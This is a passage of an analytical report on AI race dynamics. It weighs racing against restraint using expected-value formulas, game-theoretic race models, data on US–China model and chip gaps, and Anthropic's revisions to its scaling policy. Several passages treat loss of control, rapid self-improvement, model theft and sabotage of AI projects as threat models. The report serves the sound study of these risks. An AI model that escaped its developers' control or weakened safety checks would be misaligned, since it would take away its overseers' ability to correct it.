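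In the common notation, Grace's example of a developer that does best by working only on safety has v at about 0.95 and a 14 percent risk from AI built in a race. Racing with an even chance of winning is worth 0.86 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 0.84. Working only on safety lets the rival win but halves the rival's risk to 7 percent, so it is worth 0.93 × 0.95, or about 0.88.

The result does not depend much on the rival's willingness to learn. Safety work remains the better choice even if only about a sixth of its benefit carries over, rather than the half that Grace assumed. But the result does depend on v, because racing is better if a safe loss is worth less than about 0.86. Grace concedes that the models "probably aren't very good" and that the answer is sensitive to many of the inputs. The example shows that a developer can have a selfish reason to lose on purpose, but only if it does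 not mind losing much.

### Uncertain odds and responsive rivals

Nobody knows p or q, but if the two are independent, the formula depends only on their averages. A developer that is sure of a 20 percent risk and one that thinks 2 and 38 percent equally likely should make the same choice. But the average can be far from the most likely value. Suppose someone thinks that racing probably carries a 5 percent risk but sees one chance in four that the risk is 80 percent. Their average is almost 24 percent, too high for racing to be worthwhile in the first example. Medians, such as those from the survey of AI researchers, can therefore be misleading.

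Averages also mislead if racing helps most in the situations where it is most dangerous. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI improves in a sudden leap, and a racing developer has a 90 percent chance of winning but a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. In the other, progress is gradual, and the figures are 50 and 10 percent. On average, racing offers a 70 percent chance of winning at a 20 percent risk. With v = 0.5, these averages give racing a value of 0.68, slightly better than the 0.675 from slow development. But racing is worth 0.665 in the first future and 0.675 in the second, so its true value is 0.67, and the developer should not race. This link between the chance of winning and the risk is plausible, since Katzke and Futerman argued that the leap that would make victory decisive would also make AI harder to control.

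A rival may also respond by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think a country's conduct affects its opponent's. Suppose that racing raises the win probability from 50 to 70 percent if the rival stays slow, but that half the time the rival races too and restores even odds. The average gain is then 10 points, and with v = 0.5 the highest acceptable risk falls from 20.6 to 15.6 percent. If the rival always races too, racing gains nothing and any extra risk is a loss. The rival's haste also adds risk, so p has to include the danger from both sides.

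A rival may not slow down as readily as it speeds up. In Gan's model, when one company nearly stops its research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three. If the prize were smaller, the rivals could even respond to slight restraint by speeding up. A developer that expects rivals to match its restraint fully will therefore overestimate what that restraint achieves. Racing also achieves less than a developer expects if it assumes that rivals won't respond.

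With many rivals, v must be an average over those that would gain from the delay. Suppose an American company gives up 20 points of win probability by slowing down. If all 20 go to a rival whose safe victory it values at 0.2, it loses 0.16, leaving aside any change in risk. If 15 go to a domestic competitor whose victory it values at 0.9 and only 5 to the feared rival, it loses 0.055. People who warn about the worst possible winner often ignore who is actually in second place. But more rivals can also make restraint less attractive, since each developer controls a smaller part of the danger. In Gan's model, the safety improvement a company requires to accept a month's delay rises from 5.0 percent with two companies to 10.6 percent with four.

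The formula also assumes that someone finishes the race and that the danger then ends. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares two evenly matched countries to runners who could agree to cancel their race. With v = 0.5 and a 10 percent risk, an even race is worth 0.675 to each, so both should cancel it if they value the status quo at more than 0.675. Roussel and colleagues point out that the loser might still build its own superintelligence later. Unless the winner can prevent this, even a safe win leaves some risk, so winning is worth less than the formula implies.

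### Whose catastrophe counts

The values in the formula can differ between a company and humanity. For a company that counts only its profits, a catastrophe is no worse than bankruptcy, so its v is zero if losing the race would bankrupt it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies for which a disaster means only the end of future profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted the losses to society. The companies in Gan's model also ignore losses outside the industry.

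Suppose a company with v = 0.5 can raise its win probability from 50 to 70 percent by doubling the risk from 10 to 20 percent. Its expected value rises from 0.675 to 0.68, a gain of less than one percent. The choice benefits humanity only if the rival's safe victory would waste nearly half the value of a safe future.

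## How much winning is worth

People who put the value of a safe loss near zero usually expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, defined this in 2014 as technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder achieve "complete world domination". A country could finish first without gaining that much power. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years after 1945. The bombs helped it win one war but did not let it dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

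A developer, or the state behind it, would have to meet four conditions to clear that bar. Its lead has to last or grow for long enough to exploit. It has to turn better AI into military or economic power within that time. Its rivals must be unable to copy or steal the system, sabotage the project or deter the winner with weapons they already own. And it has to keep control of the AI. If each condition independently had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only about 24 percent. The conditions are linked, though, because a sudden leap in capability would make the first three more likely and the fourth less likely.

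### The case for a large prize

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that winning matters in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. Aschenbrenner expected that once AI could do the work of AI researchers, a company could run enormous numbers of copies and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The resulting superintelligence would then speed up weapons research in the same way, so a lead of a year or two could be as decisive as the technology an American-led coalition used to crush Iraq's army in 1991. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

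This reasoning holds only if faster research widens the leader's lead over its rivals. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and AI doubles the pace of its research, while the follower continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader is ahead by 15 months of work at the old pace. But if the follower gets the same boost three months after the leader did, it reaches every milestone three months later, so the lead stays at three months.

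AI is already speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May. The research organisation METR later examined the company with unusual access. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. These findings led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, to forecast that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027.

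None of this shows that one company is widening its lead, because its competitors also use AI for research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This hints that the lead is fragile, because if a few published details could help rivals catch up, part of the lead consists of knowledge they could easily acquire.

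The other reason to value winning highly is fear of what a rival would do with transformative AI. The most common worry is that an authoritarian state would dominate the world permanently, abolish free elections and entrench its control over whole populations. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies building the technology first. Earlier tyrannies fell when their subjects revolted or foreign armies defeated them. A regime whose AI could watch every citizen and defeat every army might face neither threat, so losing to it could be almost as bad as a catastrophe.

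### Why being first may not be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of this picture for the sake of argument, but question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. They first argue that supporters of racing seem to imagine a threshold of capability at which AI can overpower any AI one step below it. But domination might require a wide margin, so that a country with AI at level 30 could dominate a country with AI at level 15 but not one with AI at level 29.

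Wide margins may be hard to get. If each further improvement takes more data and computing power than the last, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. Followers can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that this might change if AI kept finding more efficient ways to train its successors, since those gains might not have the same diminishing returns.

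Even a wide lead in AI takes time to convert into power. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies, think it rather unlikely that countries can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has improved more slowly than software. Anthropic similarly argues that in civilian life, even AI that rapidly improves itself cannot find out in a week what a drug does over decades. Cyberattacks are an important exception because they need no new factories.

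A rival that has fallen behind can also steal the leader's model. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies are generally at level two or three, and only level five would withstand the most determined operations of a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that companies could reach the top levels within a few months. A theft would erase much of the lead if the rival had the skill to improve the model and enough chips to run it.

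Or the rival could attack the project, as Katzke and Futerman warned. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to make that threat a standing policy of "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay the most advanced projects but not stop progress permanently, because better chips and algorithms will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. If AI also helped the projects defend against hackers, missiles might be the only credible threat left.

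Their last argument is about the intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. This is the most likely source of an overwhelming lead, but like Katzke and Futerman, they expect such rapid progress to make loss of control more likely. A state that loses control of its AI has no strategic advantage, however powerful the AI is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign payoffs to two states. In the version that supporters of racing would accept, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. After counting the dangers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1. Because of their doubts about a decisive advantage, they also lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

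That is true only in the strict sense, because with these payoffs racing is still never the worse choice. It does equally well against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so a state with any doubt that its rival would hold back would race. But if finishing first rarely leads to domination, as the authors argue, then finishing second rarely leads to subjugation, and a state that holds back alone should get more than the 0 they assign it. If it got more than 1, restraint would never be the worse choice. The authors' case against a large prize is therefore stronger than it looks from their numbers.

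### Electricity, bombers and bombs

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from before GPT-5, Scott Alexander asks who won the race for electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, yet Toyota became as important as either of their companies. Taiwan became the centre of chip manufacturing even though others led early in computing.

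Alexander thinks AI is more like stealth bombers than nuclear weapons, because a country two years behind has worse AI rather than none. A country either had nuclear weapons or did not, and nobody could build a slightly worse bomb that destroyed half a city. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly less stealthy.

The exception is a sudden leap, in which China could turn a six-month lead over the United States into fusion power and starships overnight. But everyone Alexander knows who believes in such leaps also expects disaster, because an AI that improves so quickly leaves nobody time to fix its faults at one level of ability before it reaches the next. Alexander therefore argues that many supporters of racing are inconsistent, treating AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises its dangers but as an all-or-nothing contest when someone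 proposes a delay.

This is a good objection to anyone who holds both views, but the beliefs of Alexander's acquaintances are weak evidence about the world. Some current forecasters do fit the pattern. Mowshowitz thinks that AI could be building its own successors within a year and that such a rapid transition would probably kill everyone. Aschenbrenner doesn't fit the pattern, because he predicted an intelligence explosion but was optimistic that researchers could solve the control problem.

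Progress could also fall between the bomber and the overnight leap, fast enough to turn a six-month lag into a serious military weakness but slow enough for engineers to test each new system. METR's estimate of a doubled pace makes this scenario harder to dismiss than it was when Alexander wrote. It favors racing more than the others do, because the prize would be large and disaster would not be almost certain.

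### The leads at the end of 2026

On public tests, the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, are a few months ahead of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that an American closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight models since 2024 have trailed by roughly two to six months at release, so closed models have stayed ahead for more than two years without pulling far ahead.

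The measured gap depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

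A general index may also miss the abilities that matter most for military purposes. When British and American government institutes tested the older Kimi K3 on cyberattacks in July, it scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Yet a large gap in scores need not mean a long gap in time. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index matched closed models from only six or seven months earlier.

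None of these comparisons covers models that companies keep to themselves. A leader that stopped releasing its best systems could build up a private lead, and its rivals could no longer distil those systems. Public data is therefore better evidence of how quickly others have copied released models than of how quickly they could copy a secret one.

A lead of a few months is also worth more when progress is faster. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in an earlier trend. The table shows how many times longer the leader's task length is than the follower's, if both are on the same curve.

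| Follower's lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 | 23 |

The last column is hypothetical, but it shows how a lead could become more powerful without getting any longer. But the length of tasks AI can complete on a benchmark doesn't measure military strength, and may not even reflect ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

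It is also unclear whether the leaders are improving faster than the followers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in less than a year. METR later estimated a shorter doubling time for the best public models, which makes that less likely.

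### Chips and the routes around them

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap between models. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and to remain around four years behind until 2030. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

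China is years behind in making chips but not in models, because its companies have not had to rely on home-made chips alone. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that the foreign computing power China can use over the internet equals about a million H100 chips this year, or some twelve data centres like the one at Horinger. Chinese developers have also smuggled in Nvidia chips and distilled American models.

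The US government and American labs have moved against all three practices. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, relays a report by The Information that Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more aggressively in September. In November the US government began requiring licences for data centres in five countries that host advanced chips for Chinese users. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated in October that the gap between the two countries' best models was three to six months and could widen to nine if distillation became impossible.

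A nine-month lead would not obviously be decisive. It would be more than twice the recent lag of the best open-weight models on the general indexes, but no longer than their lag on private tests. The hardware gap could matter more later. When AI does most of the research, the size of a country's research workforce will depend on how many copies of the AI its chips can run. A rival could then steal the best model and still fall behind because it could run fewer copies. The hardware gap is the strongest current evidence that an American lead could last, although Nvidia's output does not measure American capacity, since the company also sells to other countries.

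### A prize for whom?

A company can make a fortune without dominating anyone. Scientific American reported that investors valued Anthropic at close to a trillion dollars in a funding round shortly before June 2026. Edison and Ford also profited greatly from technologies that didn't change the balance of power between countries. But a commercial lead may not last. Mozilla found that the best open model was only three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60 percent of the price. A company that depends on being ahead may therefore have to keep racing, and much of what it gains comes at competitors' expense and doesn't add to what AI does for the world.

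How much winning is worth to a state depends mostly on whether a decisive advantage is possible. If it isn't, the loser can buy or copy the technology and join with others to resist the winner. A modest lead could still hurt the loser if a war came at the wrong moment. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this kind of competition, like competition over national income, has no finish line. Gaining small advantages in such a contest is a poor reason to accept a risk of extinction.

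Who wins matters to humanity only if some winners would use the technology better than others. Alexander thinks this difference would be small after superintelligence, because there would be so much wealth that nobody would need to fight over it. He also argues that Xi Jinping imprisoned Uighurs out of fear that they would revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with a superintelligence.

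That argument is too quick, because rulers also persecute people out of conviction, and nobody can correct a ruler they can't remove. Alexander concedes that the argument relies heavily on the victor not being a sadist. It is more convincing when it compares life under a bad ruler with extinction, since people who live under one may still have some chance of a good future.

The value v of a safe loss depends largely on two judgements: how likely the rival is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and what life would be like if it did. Suppose that losing to a rival who cannot dominate anyone is worth 0.95. Then v is the average of 0.95 and the value of losing to a rival who gains the advantage, weighted by the probability of each case.

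| Chance that the rival can dominate | Domination as bad as catastrophe (0) | Domination half as good as winning (0.5) | Domination by a benign victor (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

A safe loss is nearly as good as a win if the technology spreads quickly, if nuclear deterrence survives, or if the victor leaves others free and lets them benefit, perhaps under an agreement made beforehand. It is nearly as bad as a catastrophe only if the rival is likely both to dominate and to rule terribly. Someone who puts the United States in that corner of the table has to believe that China would have a lead it could use before anyone copied, stole or destroyed its AI, and that the Chinese government would treat the defeated without mercy.

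A state can also improve its position in the table without racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could help an enemy find nuclear submarines and missiles, which would make a first strike more tempting. A country that made its submarines harder to find would reduce its chance of being dominated, so it would have less to lose from finishing second.

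## How competition raises the risk of catastrophe

Developers partly determine the risk of catastrophe by deciding how much safety work to do, though this report has so far treated that risk as fixed. A developer without rivals could take as long as it liked, but one with a rival close behind has to weigh more safety work against the chance of being overtaken. Armstrong and colleagues built their 2013 model to study this tradeoff, and several later models extend or challenge their results.

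### The price of a narrow lead

In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions. The outcomes have the same values as before, but Armstrong and colleagues call the winner's advantage enmity and write it as e, so losing to a team whose AI works is worth 1 − e.

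Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only with a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore doesn't try to overtake if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which is true when s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

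With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to try to win, which leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.3 and get a payoff of the same size, compared with 0.25 if it conceded. With an enmity of 1, the leader's limit falls to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 percent.

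The follower never overtakes the leader, and the same team would win if both took every precaution. With an enmity of 0.5, the race would then be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. Competition reduces these values to 0.4 and 0.2, so the threat of being overtaken makes each team lose more than half of what it could have had.

These risks are so high partly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that an AI built without any precautions is certain to cause a disaster. They are not forecasts, and the model is more useful for comparing different kinds of race.

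### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider races in which each team knows only its own capability, and races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In all three cases, capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a maximum μ (mu). If μ is large, skill and resources mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, at an enmity of 0.5.

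| Teams | Weight of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The risk falls as capability matters more to winning. It usually rises with the number of teams, partly because a leader with four rivals is more likely to have one close behind. But if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, the risk is already small, and adding teams lowers it further. Only weak teams cut corners in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

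The race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. In a two-team race, a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has an even chance of winning without cutting corners, so cutting them endangers a victory it might have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues call this a curse of too much information. More information doesn't always increase the danger in their formulas, though their summary suggests it does. When enmity is moderate and capability matters little, two teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

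In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the real situation was close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies can now compare their released models on public tests, so they are closer to the last column, at least until someone keeps a much better model secret.

### Luck and decisiveness

The curse of information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. Each side's chance of winning depends on its lead in score and on a number m that measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20.

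More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a precaution does more to improve a state's chances of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is worse than secrecy only when the race is very decisive. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, this happens when decisiveness (m) is above about 6.

In an open race, states that learn they are far apart have little reason to cut corners, since the result is nearly settled. Close rivals have a strong reason to do so, but only while a small advantage is likely to bring victory, and they quickly become more careful as luck plays a larger part. In a secret race, a weak state never learns that it is hopelessly behind, so it keeps taking risks.

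Publishing how capable each developer's AI is could therefore make a lopsided race safer or a close one more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to see a race as more decisive when they can predict what further research will achieve. If more computing power reliably produces better AI, a close race between developers may be decisive, and so dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where the loser's technology can cause harm. Each side then controls only part of the danger, so each takes less care. When no state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, each side chooses a safety level 45 percent lower if both sides' precautions count equally than if only the winner's count. This drop does not occur if the danger was too small for them to cut corners in the first place.

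Two cases from the nuclear age illustrate the model. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this, believed it was behind and built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. During the Second World War, American physicists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

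The cases show that states hurry when they overestimate a rival, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build a thousand missiles and still handle them all carefully. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose cases that fit their model instead of testing it on every technology race they could find.

### When safer technology brings more danger

A developer can use a safety improvement to lower its risk or to move faster. Suppose a developer values a safe loss at 0.5 and can deploy either of two systems. The cautious one gives it a 50 percent chance of winning with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and the powerful one gives it a 70 percent chance of winning with a 20 percent risk. By the formula used earlier, the cautious system is worth about 0.71 and the powerful one 0.68, so the developer deploys the cautious one. If researchers then reduce the powerful system's risk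 to 15 percent, its value rises to 0.72, so the developer switches to it and the risk of catastrophe triples from 5 to 15 percent.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show that this can happen in a race between two states. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful technology it knows how to build or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. States learn over time, so technology of a given power becomes safer the longer they wait.

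In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind may choose to wait, and above 20 percent the leader may too. A safety advance that lowers the risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore removes the reason to wait and raises the chance that the race ends in disaster.

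This complicates the selfish case for giving safety research to a rival. Sharing the research helps if the rival was going to deploy its most powerful AI anyway, which is more likely when enmity is high. If the danger was holding the rival back, a modest safety improvement could be worse than none. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can make the technology much safer, or that they should work on making a less powerful version safe.

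Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, nothing is more dangerous than a tie. But when states can wait and learn, two evenly matched states may both hold off, since each still has a good chance of winning with a safer version. The danger then comes from a state that is behind, hates to lose and has technology good enough to win if it gambles. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner, whereas a runner even further back gives up.

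China's best AI models are a few months behind America's, so this may be the more worrying description of the current race. If it is correct, export controls that keep China slightly behind could make it more reckless, although controls that left it hopelessly behind might make it less reckless. Stafford and colleagues are wary of advice to widen or narrow such gaps and would rather reduce enmity. In their model, as in the other two, less enmity never makes the race more dangerous.

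### The most reckless competitor

In the 2013 model, a careful leader makes everyone safer because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes instead that every developer has a working system and that the danger depends on the least restricted one. If any system exceeds an unknown limit, everyone dies. Otherwise, a developer that places fewer restrictions on its AI has a stronger product and a better chance of winning.

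In the simple game, a developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival gives up strength without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions until it matches that rival. In any stable outcome where no developer chooses at random, all developers take the same risk, even if some want to win more than others. The developer that most wants to win determines the level of risk, so persuading the others to value victory less does not reduce it.

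The level can be high even if nobody cares much about winning. In Polborn's numerical example, the gain from victory is only a tenth of the loss from extinction, which puts v at about 0.91. The risk grows in proportion to the freedom developers give their AI. The table follows from Polborn's formula for the safest outcome rivals can sustain.

| Developers | A 10% stronger AI beats a single rival 57% of the time | A 10% stronger AI beats a single rival 95% of the time |
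|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |

A developer with v at 0.91 would never accept a 42 percent risk in exchange for certain victory. It reaches that level of risk because each small loosening of restrictions adds little risk and greatly improves its chance of winning if the rival keeps its own restrictions unchanged. The rival then loosens its restrictions too.

Two competitors are the worst case in Polborn's model, whereas more teams usually made things worse in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team's recklessness matters only if it wins, so a team with many rivals bears less of the risk it creates. In Polborn's model, a team's recklessness can kill it whether it wins or loses, and with more rivals a small advantage is less likely to be enough to win. Transformative AI could fit either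 model. If the first system prevents all others, only its safety matters, but if several companies have dangerous systems at the same time, the safety of each one matters.

### People who play the race

These results all follow from assumptions about how rational competitors behave, but some researchers have instead watched people play games about AI competition. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, participants play governments and AI developers such as Alphabet and Baidu, and decide how to compete over several turns. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years, and reports that races had destabilising effects.

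A game like this is useful for discovering what players might try, such as a strategy that no model includes, but it is weak evidence that competition causes recklessness. The designers decide how much of a disadvantage safety precautions are and how often skipping them leads to disaster. The players know they are in a game about an AI race, and the facilitators' impressions cannot show how the same people would have behaved without a rival.

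A laboratory experiment gives firmer numbers. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, but a player who won or tied could lose everything. The probability of this loss depended on how often they had played Unsafe. For someone who always did, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

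Players had a strong temptation to choose Unsafe even in the 90 percent group. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who never did would win the prize with only a 10 percent chance of losing it, for an expected 99 points.

The experiment confirmed neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People in the 90 percent group did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than people in the 60 percent group, and a separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. When two players were level, a player who had just played Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players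 who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another.

The response to a rival's behaviour is the most convincing result, and it matches what people do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But it is only a correlation, and the researchers found it after their planned tests had failed. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people more reckless than they would have been alone. Reckless players also endangered only themselves, whereas recklessness in a race to build dangerous AI would put everyone at risk of dying.

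### Promises that depend on rivals

The behaviour of actual AI companies would be better evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

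Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

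Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains the change with reasoning much like Polborn's. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, but, like a player in a trust game, it makes some commitments to follow them when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

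The difference between the two lists roughly shows what Anthropic thinks it can't promise on its own. One threshold is AI that could replace all of the company's researchers or that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that, at that point, every frontier developer make a strong case that even the most powerful states couldn't do catastrophic harm by stealing its models. Anthropic's own commitment is to do ambitious research into how to achieve such security. METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before suggests that this threshold may not be far away. Besides competition, another reason for the difference may be that nobody yet knows how to protect a model that well.

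The clause is direct evidence that a leading developer regards its rivals' conduct as a reason to promise less. It doesn't show that competition has already made any model more dangerous. Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The change may also be smaller than it looks, because earlier versions already allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, as Karnofsky (2026) points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

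A company that drops a promise also has an interest in blaming its rivals, because competition is a more respectable reason than profit. Investors and customers want new models quickly, so outsiders can't easily tell whether competition or profit was the motive. Anthropic's call in June for a coordinated slowdown is at least consistent with the reason it gave.

### Safety that pays for itself

Many precautions don't slow a developer down. Training an AI to do what its users intend makes it both safer and more useful. Businesses will not keep paying for an agent that deletes their files, so companies competing for their business have to compete on reliability too. Research on how AI works can also help engineers both control and improve it. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the same growth in knowledge lets states build either more powerful or safer versions of a technology.

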